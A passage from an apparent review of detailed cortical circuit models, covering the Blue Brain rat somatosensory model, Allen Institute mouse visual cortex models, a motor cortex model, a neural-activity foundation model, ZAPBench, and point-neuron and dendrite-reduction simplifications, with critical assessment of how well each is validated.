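The team built the anatomy in mostly the same steps as in 2015, but placed the cells in a three-dimensional atlas so that the simulated cortex has a realistic thickness and curvature. Curvature squeezes or stretches the deep layers relative to the upper ones, and this alone can make the number of neurons in a layer vary by about 25 percent.

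The other change is in the wiring over longer distances. Most of the traced cells came from slices, and such tracings don't capture the detail of axons beyond about a millimetre, so contacts between the traced shapes can't predict longer connections. For these, Reimann and colleagues used maps of how strongly each region projects to the others, and placed synapses on the target cells until the totals matched the maps.

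Many of the measurements came from the wrong animal, the wrong age or the wrong part of the cortex:

| Borrowed from | Used for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Rat | Strength and layout of connections between subregions |
| Adult | Two-week-old | Shape of the cortex, from an adult atlas scaled down |
| Whisker area | Other subregions | Thalamic inputs, and recordings to compare with |

To transfer the connection maps, Reimann and colleagues marked corresponding points on flattened maps of mouse and rat cortex and stretched the triangles between them to fit. One reviewer of their paper found this surprising, since simple stretching isn't accurate enough even to align the brains of two people. The reviewer also objected to treating a young cortex as a shrunken adult one and to giving every subregion the same relative layer thicknesses. They replied that relative thickness varies by 2 to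 5 percent within the whisker area, but that the top layer's relative thickness differs by up to 33 percent between the whisker and hind-limb areas. They left a correction to future versions.

Isbister and colleagues defend mixing data sources as normal practice, citing a review that lists 19 data-driven models of rodent cortical circuits, all of which mix sources in some way. That is a fair description of the field, and mixing may do little harm when modeling general features of rodent cortex. But when such a model disagrees with an experiment, it is hard to tell whether the rules or the borrowed numbers are wrong.

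### Replacing the missing input

Even at this size, the model supplies only part of its own input. Isbister and colleagues estimate that the full model lacks about twice as many synapses as it contains. For the smaller block of seven columns that they used for most simulations, the figure is about seven times. (A column here is a piece of cortex about half a millimetre across that runs through all layers, roughly the size of the 2015 model.) These figures are rough and don't agree well with the 2015 estimate that a single column, though smaller, lacked only four times as many synapses as it had.

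With nothing in place of these synapses, the network was silent. The team therefore gave each neuron a fluctuating excitatory conductance g at its cell body, which follows

dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √D · χ(t)

The first term pulls g back towards its mean g₀ over a time τ. The second pushes it up and down at random, where χ is noise and D sets its size. If σ is the standard deviation of g, then D = 2σ²/τ. The team sets g₀ and σ as percentages of the cell's resting conductance. For example, if a cell's resting conductance is 10 nanosiemens, a mean of 20 percent gives it an average of 2 nanosiemens of extra excitatory conductance.

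The percentages have to differ between groups of cells. When every neuron received the same percentage, some groups fired too much and others stayed silent, or the whole network burst at once. Isbister and colleagues divided the cells into nine groups by layer and by whether they excite or inhibit other cells. They used the same ratio of σ to g₀ for all nine groups, which leaves ten free parameters, nine means and one ratio.

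An algorithm found the nine means. It first simulated the neurons without connections to determine how each group's firing rate depends on the injected input. It then switched the connections on, measured how much the rates changed, and used the result to improve the inputs for the next round. Five rounds of ten short simulations were enough.

Published firing rates are too high by an unknown factor, because electrodes that record spikes from outside the cells tend to miss cells that rarely fire. The team therefore set its target rates to a fraction of the published ones, trying ten fractions from 0.1 to 1. At the lowest settings, some groups of inhibitory cells stayed above their targets because they fired even with no input.

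One result supports this way of filling the gap. The groups that needed the most injected input were also those missing the most synapses according to a separate estimate, which the algorithm was not given. Still, the injected noise is independent for each cell, while real inputs from other areas arrive on dendrites and often rise and fall together. Isbister and colleagues expect that correlated inputs would make the network's spontaneous activity more correlated. Random noise can keep cells close to firing, but it can't carry the information that other brain areas would send, which limits how far such a block can reproduce a functioning brain.

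### Five experiments, two of them for calibration

Isbister and colleagues describe a strict principle for the other parameters. Once the team has set a parameter at one level, such as the strength of a synapse, they do not change it later to make the network behave. This protects against the problem of degeneracy, since otherwise a modeller could reach nearly any firing pattern by adjusting billions of synapses. They report recreating five laboratory experiments with a single set of parameters:

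| Experiment | Original tissue | Role | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flick of one whisker | Whisker cortex, anaesthetised rats | Calibration | 21 of 72 settings gave acceptable timing |
| Whisker touching an object | Whisker cortex, awake mice | Calibration | The same settings worked; layer 4 responded too late |
| Silencing layer 4 cells during whisker contact | Whisker cortex, mice | Test | Response in layers 2 and 3 shrank, as in the animals |
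| Driving one class of inhibitory cell while the animal views patterns | Visual cortex, mice | Test | Broadly the same changes, with some mismatches |
| Signalling by firing rate or by synchrony | Brain slices | Test, under different conditions | Inhibitory cell types again differed in how well they carried the signals; far more active cells needed |

The team used two whisker experiments to choose the model's settings. They varied the calcium level, the noise ratio, the fraction of published firing rates and the number of active thalamic fibres, and kept the combinations whose responses began and faded at about the right times. The timing therefore matches the recordings partly because the team selected for it. They did not select for response size, so its close match to the recordings in most layers is stronger evidence for the model. However, because of the firing rates they saw in later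 network simulations, they used the strongest of the available values, instead of the average, for the connection from the thalamus to excitatory cells in layer 5.

The remaining three experiments all used calcium at 1.05 millimolar and firing rates at 0.3 of the published values. This calcium level is within the range measured in waking animals, unlike the level at the 2015 operating point.

The model's clearest success is reproducing an experiment on layer 4. In mice, experimenters had used light to silence pyramidal cells in layer 4 and found that cells in layers 2 and 3 responded less to whisker stimulation. Silencing these cells in the model had the same effect. The team then cut only the connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3, leaving the layer 4 cells active, which no laboratory can do yet. The result was almost identical, which suggests that layer 4 affects the upper layers by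 exciting them directly rather than through inhibitory cells. In further cuts, layer 5 contributed much less than layer 4, and layer 6 almost nothing. Experimenters could test these predictions with better tools for targeting cells.

The visual experiment was a harder test because the model represents touch cortex, not visual cortex. Activating inhibitory cells that carry the marker protein parvalbumin changed how pyramidal cells responded to contrast much as it does in mice. Inhibitory cells that carry another marker, somatostatin, respond reliably to contrast in mice but did not in the model. In layer 6, the parvalbumin cells fired less as the simulated light activating them grew stronger. Other researchers have seen this paradoxical effect in the deep layers of mouse cortex, though under different conditions.

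In slices, activating ten pyramidal cells was enough to produce a readable signal in the inhibitory cells. The team ran the model with the noise and low calcium of a living brain, and expected a weaker signal. They found little signal with ten cells but a clear one with a thousand. This result is closer to a prediction than a test, because nobody had measured the effect in a living animal, and the number could still turn out to be wrong.

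The simulated voltage responses of 27 types of synaptic connection correlate with the measured ones at 0.99. This match is not biological validation, because Isbister and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the synapses against the same data they had used to set them. They reused all the data because recordings of connected pairs of neurons are so scarce.

### How much of the model the results needed

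The editors at *eLife* judged the results of Isbister and colleagues' paper solid but noted that a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them. One reviewer observed that only one figure shows simulations of the whole model. Most of the other figures used seven columns or fewer, and seven columns contain about 212,000 neurons, a twentieth of the total. The reviewer also found it odd to compare the model with whisker recordings when it leaves out the whisker area. The authors replied that they knew of no equivalent recordings from the areas they had modelled, and that they had to get single columns right before the whole model could work.

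The full model showed things that seven columns could not. Its activity split into patches about 400 µm in radius that acted independently, with sharp changes at the boundaries between some subregions. When the team stimulated the forelimb area, other areas that received strong connections from it responded 60 to 100 milliseconds later. The response at the most active of these distant sites was confined to layer 6, and the team knew of no recordings that would confirm this.

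The full model was stable only when firing rates were no higher than a quarter of the published ones. At 0.3 of the published rates, the setting used for the three tests in seven columns, it went into synchronised bursts that resemble epilepsy. Isbister and colleagues take this as a prediction that real cortex cannot sustain higher rates. They add that the true rates are probably near 0.3, since some patches reached that level even with a lower target. But the team kept the input settings from the seven-column block, although the full model's long connections add 45 percent more synapses to each neuron. Some of the bursting might therefore come from excitation that they counted twice, once as injected noise and again as explicit connections.

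### The dispute over statistical wiring

Critics of the project, including the French neurophysiologist Yves Frégnac, object to wiring a cortex from statistics. They argue that the average density of synapses and the average chance that two cell types connect don't determine what a circuit computes, because two networks with the same averages can still differ in which cells are connected. In mouse visual cortex, for example, pyramidal cells connect to each other more often if they respond to similar images. This pattern comes from development and experience and can't be seen in the cells' shapes and positions, so an algorithm that looks only at where branches cross would miss it.

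The modellers reply that their method is less random than it sounds. Reimann and colleagues reject the common comparison to Peters' rule, the old idea that axons connect to whatever dendrites they overlap, in proportion to the overlap. In their procedure, contacts between the same two cells tend to be kept or removed together. The resulting network contains tightly connected groups of cells that would rarely arise by chance, similar to groups found in real tissue. They argue that the usual method, in which a modeller sets the probability of a connection between each pair of cell types, cannot reproduce such groups. They also consider failures informative, because where cell shapes don't predict the connections, something else must determine which cells connect.

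Comparing the model's connection rates with measured ones gave mixed results. Reimann and colleagues collected values from 124 publications and found that they vary widely, from 0 to 88 percent for one pairing in layers 2 and 3. They say the model's values that fell outside the published range were mostly for pairings with only one or two sources. A reviewer of their paper counted differently and concluded that about half of the pairings disagree with the data, which was concerning because so many later studies rely on this model. Both can be true, since a pairing with a single source has a narrow range, and the model's value can easily fall outside it.

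Electron microscopy showed that some inhibitory cells connect more selectively than they do in the algorithm's wiring. Isbister and colleagues rewired those cells to match the observed selectivity and ran the model again. The inhibitory cells then received more inhibition and needed more injected input to reach the same firing rates. After a stimulus, responses grew strongly in layers 2 and 3, shrank slightly in layers 5 and 6, and came later in all layers. These changes occurred even though the team had rewired only a minority of cells and had readjusted the synapses to keep the average strengths the same.

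The modellers have answered the charge of randomness but not the charge that they ignore function.

Keeping contacts in clusters makes the network's structure more realistic, but the connections still don't depend on whether two cells respond to the same touch. This may be acceptable in a model of generic rat cortex if learning rules could later shape the connections, but not in an emulation of one animal, whose memories presumably depend on which of the many possible contacts became synapses.

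### The end of the project and what remains

The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024 with detailed models of parts of the rodent brain but no simulation of a whole one. It released much of what it had built. Neuroscience News' *3D Brain Models Unlock New Insights Into Memory and Connectivity* reported that the project had opened its models to other scientists, along with tools for studying them. The *eLife* physiology paper at first came with only the seven-column block. The full model followed after a reviewer asked for more detail about what was available, in the SONATA format and with the code to simulate it. The rewired version is available for the seven-column block. A separate deposit, *A Model of Rat Non-barrel Somatosensory Cortex Anatomy*, contains the anatomy.

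Open release matters more here than for a small model, because few outsiders could rebuild 4.2 million neurons from a description. Isbister and colleagues concede that other groups could not use the 2015 model in the same way. Studies using the new model have looked at how synapses change with learning, how activity spreads between areas, and which cells generate the signals that an EEG picks up from the scalp. One used simulated electrodes to estimate how much real electrodes overstate firing rates, and got the same factor of about 0.3. The project's own researchers wrote most of these studies, so the model has had little independent testing.

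The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that took over the work in 2025, runs an online platform built on the project's models and software. Users can browse the data, build models of single cells and circuits, and run simulated experiments on them in virtual laboratories.

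## Mouse cortex models compared with recordings from living animals

The Allen Institute in Seattle could compare its model with living animals more closely than the Blue Brain Project could. Its researchers modeled the primary visual cortex (V1) of the mouse because the institute had large surveys of the cells there and recordings from the same area in awake animals.

### The Allen Institute's model of visual cortex

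Billeh, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models*, modelled a cylinder of V1 with 230,924 neurons. The 51,978 neurons in the core, within 400 µm of the centre, have branching shapes, with voltage-gated channels only in the cell body. A ring of 178,946 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons surrounds the core, out to 845 µm. Without the ring, cells near the edge of the core would lack many of their neighbours and fire abnormally. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, the neurons belong to 17 classes and use more than 100 different cell models. Layer 1 has one inhibitory class, and each deeper layer has one excitatory class and three inhibitory ones.

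A simulated lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, turns any image or film into spike trains from 17,400 cells. A random source that fires 1,000 times a second represents input from the rest of the brain.

The team took starting values for the synapses from physiological experiments. It then adjusted the connections within V1 layer by layer until the firing resembled recordings made with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with a recording site every 20 µm that pick up spikes at all depths of the cortex. To compare the model with living mice, the team used drifting gratings, striped patterns that move across a screen. For each cell class and layer, it compared the average firing rate, how strongly cells preferred one orientation of the stripes, and how strongly they preferred one direction of movement. In a common version of the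 direction index, a cell that fires 12 times a second for stripes moving right and 4 times for stripes moving left scores (12 − 4)/(12 + 4) = 0.5.

The model's firing rates and both kinds of selectivity were consistent with recorded responses to gratings. However, it responded too slowly when a stimulus first appeared, and it matched the recordings less reliably for other kinds of image. The match in firing rates is weak evidence because the team tuned the connections to produce it. The selectivity is only slightly better evidence, because Billeh and colleagues worked out the rules for how strongly each class connects to the others while trying to reproduce the recordings. Other laboratories can test those rules in real tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that independent experiments have confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. Other researchers have since used the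 point-neuron version of the model to study how V1 responds to sudden visual motion, as in *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations*.

### A second kind of measurement

Besides spikes, Neuropixels probes record the local field potential, a slower voltage signal produced by currents in the fluid outside the cells. It comes mostly from synaptic input. Researchers use the way this potential varies with depth to calculate the current source density, which estimates where current flows into cells (a sink) and where it flows out (a source). An excitatory synapse creates a sink at its location, and an equal current has to leave the cell elsewhere.

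Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, tested the Allen model on this measurement. They used public recordings from 44 mice shown a bright full-screen flash for 250 ms, and extracted the pattern that the mice had in common, which explains half of the variance between animals. They scored the model by its earth mover's distance from this pattern, which is the least work needed to reshape one pattern into the other if each is treated as a heap of earth spread over depth and time. On a scale where the most unusual mouse scored 1, 39 of the 44 mice scored below 0.5 and the model scored 1.84. The model had a strong sink in the deep layers, but the sinks and sources that mice show in the upper and middle layers were missing or too weak.

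The model's firing rates in response to the flash were also too high in every group of cells, though in three of the five groups they were within the range of individual mice. Rimehaug and colleagues corrected the rates first, starting by weakening the excitatory synapses on fast-spiking inhibitory cells by 30 percent. This left the other cells with too little inhibition, so they reduced excitation and increased inhibition among those cells, multiplying synaptic strengths by factors from 0.2 to 2.5, until every group's rates were within the range of individual mice. These changes hardly affected the pattern of electrical current.

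| Version of the model | Distance from the typical current pattern | Firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.84 | Too high; two of five groups outside the range of the mice |
| Synaptic strengths rescaled | 1.26 | All groups within the range |
| Feedback added | 0.41 | All groups within the range |

The model lacked the feedback that V1 receives from higher visual areas. Anatomists had found that much of this feedback ends on the upper dendrites of pyramidal cells. In the recordings, cells in several higher areas fired most about 60 ms after the flash, when the sinks and sources missing from the model appear. Rimehaug and colleagues therefore fed the model spikes recorded from one higher area, LM. They scaled down the new synapses and the random background input until the firing rates were normal again. They also moved the excitatory synapses on layer 6 cells closer to the cell body,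 which shrank the deep sink. With these changes, the model's pattern of sinks and sources was as close to the typical mouse pattern as most individual mice's patterns are.

The missing feedback had not shown up in firing rates because a cell's spikes depend mainly on how much current reaches its cell body, and other inputs can supply the same amount. A synapse 150 µm above the cell body and one 150 µm below it, on similar branches, have about the same effect there, but their sinks are 300 µm apart, or 15 recording sites on the probe. Rimehaug and colleagues demonstrated this by moving all the excitatory synapses on layer 4 pyramidal cells to the lower dendrites. Those cells' share of the current pattern roughly doubled, while their firing rate stayed essentially the same. Spikes therefore mostly constrain how strong the synapses are, and currents mostly constrain where on the cell they sit.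 Position can still affect spiking, since moving the same synapses to the upper dendrites lowered the firing rate.

With the pattern reproduced, they removed parts of the model to find out what caused each feature.

| Time after the flash | Feature | Main cause in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | Brief sink in layer 4 | Input from the thalamus |
| 50 ms | Lasting sink in layers 5 and 6 | Thalamic input and connections within V1, both onto layer 6 pyramidal cells |
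| 60 ms | Lasting sink in layers 1 to 3 | Partly feedback onto upper dendrites |
| 60 ms | Lasting source in layer 4 | Partly the return current from that feedback |

The final score of 0.41 is the result of fitting, since the team changed the model until the pattern appeared. Better evidence for the revised model is that it still had realistic selectivity for gratings, although the team had made all the changes using flashes. The model also makes a prediction that was not used in the tuning. Silencing the feedback 60 ms after the flash should turn the source in layer 4 into a sink, and the sink above it should fade after about 70 ms.

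The test has some weaknesses. The score compares only the shape of the two patterns, so a model whose currents were all ten times too large would score just as well. The model also replays the feedback from LM to V1, so LM produces the same spikes whatever V1 does, whereas in a mouse V1 drives LM. Rimehaug and colleagues expect that other parameter values would match the data equally well. They did not search for them because one simulated second takes about 90 minutes on 384 processor cores, and an automatic search needs thousands of runs.

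### Training the circuit automatically

A newer Allen Institute model avoids this much computation by using point neurons instead of branching cells. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a V1 model of about 67,000 neurons in 19 classes, with about 24 million connections. They took the connection probabilities between classes from electron microscopy of mouse visual cortex, and the connection strengths from recordings of connected pairs of neurons. Like Jaxley, the simulator is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust millions of synapses together. Training takes about 6.5 hours on one graphics processor.

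Training could change the strength of connections within V1 and of the background input. It could not add or remove connections or make an excitatory synapse inhibitory, and it penalised strengths that departed from the measured distributions. The training stimuli were half-second clips of a grey screen and of high-contrast gratings. The training targets were the firing rates and selectivity of each cell class, and the synchrony of the excitatory cells. Ito and colleagues then compared the network's responses with Neuropixels recordings, using a similarity score that is higher for closer matches. The table gives the median score across cell classes.

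| Measure | Used in training? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rates, grey screen | Yes | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Firing rates, gratings | Yes | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Orientation selectivity | Yes | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Firing rates, natural images | No | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Selectivity among natural images | No | 0.32 | 0.58 |

On the natural images, which are the real test, the scores are only a little lower than on the gratings. The recordings come from the same survey, though, so the test covers new stimuli but not new animals. The model also predicted that near-projecting cells, a type of layer 5 cell, would respond less consistently to repeated images than other layer 5 cells. All the excitatory cells in that layer had the same training targets, so the difference had to come from the wiring. Ito and colleagues found the same difference in a mouse whose visual cortex other researchers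 had recorded and traced under an electron microscope.

Without the penalty on unrealistic synaptic strengths, the network could still match the firing statistics, but it lost the realistic relation between a synapse's strength and the responses of the two cells it joins. This is another example of degeneracy, in a network based on far more data than the lobster circuit. Current source density, which showed that the older model lacked feedback, can't be calculated directly from this model because a point neuron has no separate places for current to enter and leave. The code and data are available through the Allen Institute's *Differentiable Biorealistic V1 Model Resources*.

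### Motor cortex at rest, in movement and under interference

A model of mouse motor cortex has been tested twice by interfering with the circuit, which is a harder test than watching it. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits*, by Dura-Bernal and colleagues (2023), describes the model, which was built in NetPyNE. It is a cylinder 300 µm wide and 1,350 µm deep, with 10,073 neurons and more than 30 million synapses, and it receives input from two parts of the thalamus and five areas of cortex.

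Most of the model's detail is in layer 5, which has two kinds of pyramidal cell. Pyramidal tract (PT) cells send their axons down towards the brainstem and spinal cord. Intratelencephalic (IT) cells send theirs to other parts of the cortex and to the striatum, a region beneath the cortex. A PT cell has 706 compartments and a layer 5 IT cell has 325, while most other cells have six or three.

The team assembled the model's parts from 31 studies and filled the gaps with a grid search, which kept parameter values that gave plausible firing in every group of cells. Many combinations qualified, and the team picked one. It did not tune the model to the recordings of firing rates and field potentials in living mice, so they provide a test of it. The test is weak for activity at rest, because the search had already selected for plausible firing rates over more than 20,000 simulations.

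To represent rest and movement, the modellers changed the firing rate of the input from the motor thalamus and the effect of noradrenaline, a neuromodulator released in motor cortex during movement. In PT cells, noradrenaline reduces Ih, a current that normally dampens input arriving on the dendrites. The table shows mean firing rates in layer 5B, the lower part of layer 5, in spikes per second.

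| Condition | Thalamic input | Ih in PT cells | Model | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Up to 5 per second | 75% | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Movement | Up to 10 per second | 25% | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Movement, noradrenaline blocked | Up to 10 per second | 100% | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Movement, motor thalamus inactivated | None | 25% | 4.0 | 2.2 |

The averages in the rows for rest and movement hide errors in the separate cell types, despite being close to the mouse data. At rest, the median rate for all layer 5B pyramidal cells was 4.8 in the model and 5.1 in mice. For IT cells alone it was 6.5 in the model and 3.2 in mice, and for PT cells it was 1.8 in the model and 4.6 in mice. The model's IT cells were about twice as active as those in mice and its PT cells less than half as active, so the two errors cancelled in the combined median.

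During movement, the average firing rate of the model's PT cells rose from 1.5 to 11.9 spikes per second, while that of its IT cells fell from 6.7 to 1.9. The recorded IT cells also slowed down, from 3.5 to 2.4. Only three PT cells were recorded, which is too few to decide whether the model is right about them. One sped up much as in the model and two slowed down, so this data set gives little direct support to the model's most interesting result, that PT cells dominate during movement.

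The field potentials are stronger evidence. When mice move, slow waves in layer 5 weaken and gamma waves (30 to 80 Hz) strengthen. From rest to movement, the gamma band's share of total power rose by 0.39 in the model and 0.38 in mice, although nobody had tuned the model to field potentials. The slow waves' share fell in both, but twice as much in the model.

Blocking noradrenaline and inactivating the thalamus both changed the model's activity in the right direction, but by much too little. Blocking noradrenaline during movement cut the layer 5B firing rate by 85 percent in mice and 19 percent in the model. Inactivating the thalamus cut it by 74 percent in mice and 42 percent in the model. The model did better on the cells that fire faster during movement, where inactivating the thalamus lowered the rate from 11.3 to 4.2 spikes per second in mice and from 13.3 to 6.3 in the model. At rest,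 inactivating the thalamus lowered the layer 5B rate to 1.1 spikes per second in mice but had almost no effect in the model, where the rate stayed at 3.9.

Dura-Bernal and colleagues then tested what the model might be missing. Noradrenaline also affects potassium channels, so they raised potassium conductance by 50 percent in all excitatory cells for the condition with noradrenaline blocked. The resting rate of layer 5B IT cells fell from 7.0 to 1.7, close to the 2.0 in mice. The thalamus also drives other cortical areas that feed motor cortex, so they reduced the input from two of those areas when the thalamus was silent. This lowered the resting rate in layer 5B from 3.9 to 2.8, still well above the recorded value.

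Both repairs have independent biological support, and finding them is a good use of a detailed model because each points to a mechanism. The revised model still needs a new experiment to test it, and the paper offers predictions to test. It predicts that the deepest PT cells fire strongly only when thalamic input and noradrenaline are both high, and that PT and IT cells suppress each other through the same inhibitory cells. In the model, PT cells supply 10 percent of the excitation those inhibitory cells receive at rest and 55 percent during movement.

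The modellers set the inputs to values typical of a moving mouse and looked at how the circuit responded, so these results do not show that the circuit could start a movement. The model has no body, and it represents other brain regions only as random spike trains with fixed average rates.

### Predicting activity without the circuit

A model can predict neural activity without simulating the circuit. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network to predict activity in the visual cortex of mice watching videos. A foundation model is trained on a large, varied data set so that others can adapt it to new tasks. This one has a shared core, trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. Other parts correct for where the eyes are pointing and how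 alert the mouse is. The last part gives each recorded neuron a position in the visual field and 512 weights, which determine how much it responds to each feature the core detects.

To adapt the model to a new mouse, Wang and colleagues froze the core and trained only the other parts. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the best correlation any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. With less than 30 minutes of video from a new mouse, the median neuron scored above 0.65. Networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour to reach that score. The adapted models were also better at predicting responses to patterns that had never appeared in training, such as moving dots and flashing spots. They could be used to measure neurons' preferences too. For the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest preference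 for one orientation, the preferred orientation in the model was typically within 4 degrees of the one in the mouse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* repeated this kind of check in three more mice, and found that images designed to excite neurons were much the same whether the researchers used real responses or the model's.

The cells in the Allen and NetPyNE models are typical members of a class, wired by statistical rules, so no simulated neuron corresponds to a particular neuron in a mouse. Modellers can compare the distribution of firing rates in a layer with recordings, but they can't test whether the model predicts how a particular recorded neuron responds to a given moment of a film.

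Still, the foundation model is a simulation in the roadmap's narrow sense. Its internal units are video features learned from a different group of mice, and don't represent neurons or synapses. The simulated neurons are only outputs and do not affect one another, so deleting those in layer 4 would leave every other prediction unchanged, whereas silencing layer 4 neurons in a mouse or in the Blue Brain model affects other neurons. The training data cover only excitatory cells in animals passively watching a screen.

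The model contains some information about structure, even though it had no anatomical data. From a neuron's 512 weights, a simple classifier could identify its anatomical type, out of 11, with 32 percent accuracy, against 9 percent by chance. Related studies used the weights to predict which neurons connect, beyond what the closeness of their branches explains. The Blue Brain wiring lacks this link between connections and function, and a modeller could in principle use such weights to add it to a detailed network.

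### The missing pass mark

Neither the Allen models nor the motor cortex model had to reach an agreed score. Rimehaug and colleagues accepted a model if it fell within the range of individual mice, and noted that quantitative measures were still fairly uncommon for detailed models of this size. Ito and colleagues reported similarity scores without a threshold. The motor cortex team looked for agreement with published firing rates, but these differ enough that a model could pass or fail depending on the data set chosen. Three data sets for layer 5 pyramidal cells have medians of 1.7, 2.4 and 7.6 spikes per second. The model's 5.5 was statistically indistinguishable from the highest of these, which came from only 64 cells.

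The range of variation across animals is a sensible standard for a model of a generic mouse, but it is too loose for an emulation of one mouse. The roadmap's softer definition allows errors no larger than the brain's own noise, and Rimehaug and colleagues found that patterns of electrical current generally varied less between repeated trials in one mouse than between the averages of different mice. A model could therefore fall within the range across mice and still differ from the mouse it was supposed to copy by more than that mouse varies between trials.

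Benchmarks let researchers score different models in the same way. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for the whole brain of a six-day-old zebrafish. The fish is transparent at that age, so a microscope could record 71,721 neurons for two hours while the animal saw nine kinds of visual scene. A model receives either 4 or 256 frames of activity, each 0.9 seconds long, and must forecast every neuron's activity for the next 32 frames, about half a minute. The score is the average absolute difference between forecast and recording. The benchmark reserves the last part of the data and one entire type of scene for testing, so that models can't score well simply by memorising.

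Lueckmann and colleagues also scored some simple forecasts, such as repeating each neuron's recent average. The machine-learning models they tried generally did better, but with clear room for improvement. A network that worked directly on the video of the brain did best. Models that forecast from each neuron's extracted activity seemed to make little use of the other neurons' activity, which is surprising because neurons drive each other.

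Biophysical models may also enter, but the format does not suit them. The microscope measures the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein about once a second, while a spike lasts a millisecond, so a detailed model would have to convert its spikes into a slow, blurred signal before scoring. It would also need starting values for the thousands of variables in each neuron, and the recording gives only one number per cell per frame. A black-box network does not need these values, so it could outscore a detailed model that has the right mechanisms.

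ZAPBench also scores only undisturbed activity, so it doesn't test predictions of what happens when someone silences part of the brain. It may become more useful for emulation once the recorded fish's wiring has been mapped. After the recording, the researchers imaged the fish's brain with an electron microscope, and in 2025 specialists were checking the automated tracing of its neurons and synapses. With the finished map, a modeller could build a network from the fish's wiring and test it against the activity recorded from the same fish, which has not been possible before for a whole vertebrate brain.

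## Experiments that remove detail from the models

When a detailed model matches data from an animal, the match does not show which details produced it. Modellers can test a detail by removing it and running both versions on the same input. If the outputs barely change, the detail was unnecessary for those outputs, and leaving it out can greatly reduce the computation needed.

### Moving every synapse to the cell body

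Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2016), in *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, turned the Blue Brain Project's 2015 model into a network of point neurons, one for each of its 31,346 cells. They began by moving every synapse from its dendrite to the cell body. A distant synapse would then act too strongly and too fast, so they passed its current through a filter:

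τ · di_soma/dt = −i_soma + w · i_syn

Here i_syn is the current at the synapse, i_soma is the current the cell body receives, w is the fraction of the synaptic current that reaches the cell body, and τ measures how much the dendrite spreads that current out in time. To find w and τ, they activated test synapses along the dendrites while replaying activity from the full network. In the upper dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal cells, w fell below 0.1 and τ reached 35 ms.

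They then replaced each cell with a generalised integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron in which every spike leaves behind a current and a change in threshold that both fade. An algorithm fitted each replacement's 14 parameters to three minutes of the detailed cell's simulated currents and voltages. About a fifth of the fits were too poor to use, so the team gave those cells a working model from another cell of the same type.

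Rössert and colleagues measured the accuracy of single cells by how often their spikes coincided with those of the detailed cell. Excitatory cells scored below 50 percent on average without the filter and considerably higher with it. They also repeated the simulated experiments from 2015 on the whole network. The point-neuron network still switched from irregular firing to network-wide bursts as calcium rose, at nearly the same concentration, and most cells kept their characteristic responses to a whisker flick.

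The point-neuron model reproduced other properties less well. When thalamic fibres fired together, the response at the centre of the block was 25 percent weaker than in the detailed model, and it spread poorly to the edge. Correlations between groups of cells faded over a shorter distance, with a length constant of 176 µm instead of 284 µm. The precisely timed three-cell sequences became rarer, although they returned when the team raised calcium almost to the switching point. At a lower level of injected current, the network's background activity was too high, even though the fitting data had included that level. Rössert and colleagues could not tell whether the weaker correlations came from point neurons in general or from their own method.

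The researchers ran both networks in NEURON and reported no overall gain in speed. They estimated that grouping similar filters could cut the synaptic processes in each cell from thousands to at most 36, but the grouping made the single-cell models less accurate. They acknowledged that the method can't capture nonlinear computation within a dendrite.

### The visual cortex model and its twin

The Allen Institute built two versions of its model of mouse visual cortex. One has branching cells at its core, and the other consists entirely of point neurons. According to the institute, each neuron in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, with the same position, inputs and targets. *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* describes the kind of point neuron used, which the institute's modellers fitted to recordings from real cells.

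Billeh and colleagues compared the two versions with each other and with recordings from mice. The distributions of firing rates were similar, and the point-neuron version needed far less computing power.

This result is weaker evidence against the importance of dendrites than it appears. The modellers tuned the synapses of each version towards the same recordings, so the experiment shows that a point-neuron network can reach those firing rates, but not that the dendrites had no effect in the branching network. Those dendrites also had no voltage-gated channels, so they could do little computation. The point-neuron version has no currents spread across depth, so if the institute had built only that version, it would not have noticed that the model lacked feedback.

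### Replacing each dendrite with a cylinder

Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models*, kept some of the cell's shape. Their program, Neuron_Reduce, replaces each dendrite that leaves the cell body, with all its branches, by a single unbranched cylinder. The cylinder keeps the original membrane properties. Its length and diameter follow from the transfer resistance, which is the steady voltage change at the cell body per unit of current injected somewhere on the dendrite. For a cylinder of length L, measured in length constants, the transfer resistance at distance X is

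R(X) = R∞ · cosh(L − X) / sinh(L)

where R∞ depends on the diameter. The program matches R at the near end to the real dendrite's input resistance, and R at the far end to that of the electrically most remote tip. For example, if current at the tip has half the effect of current at the near end, then cosh(L) = 2 and L is 1.32. A synapse with 75 percent of the near-end effect then goes 0.35 length constants out. Synapses from different branches can end up at the same place, where NEURON handles them as one process while keeping their separate arrival times.

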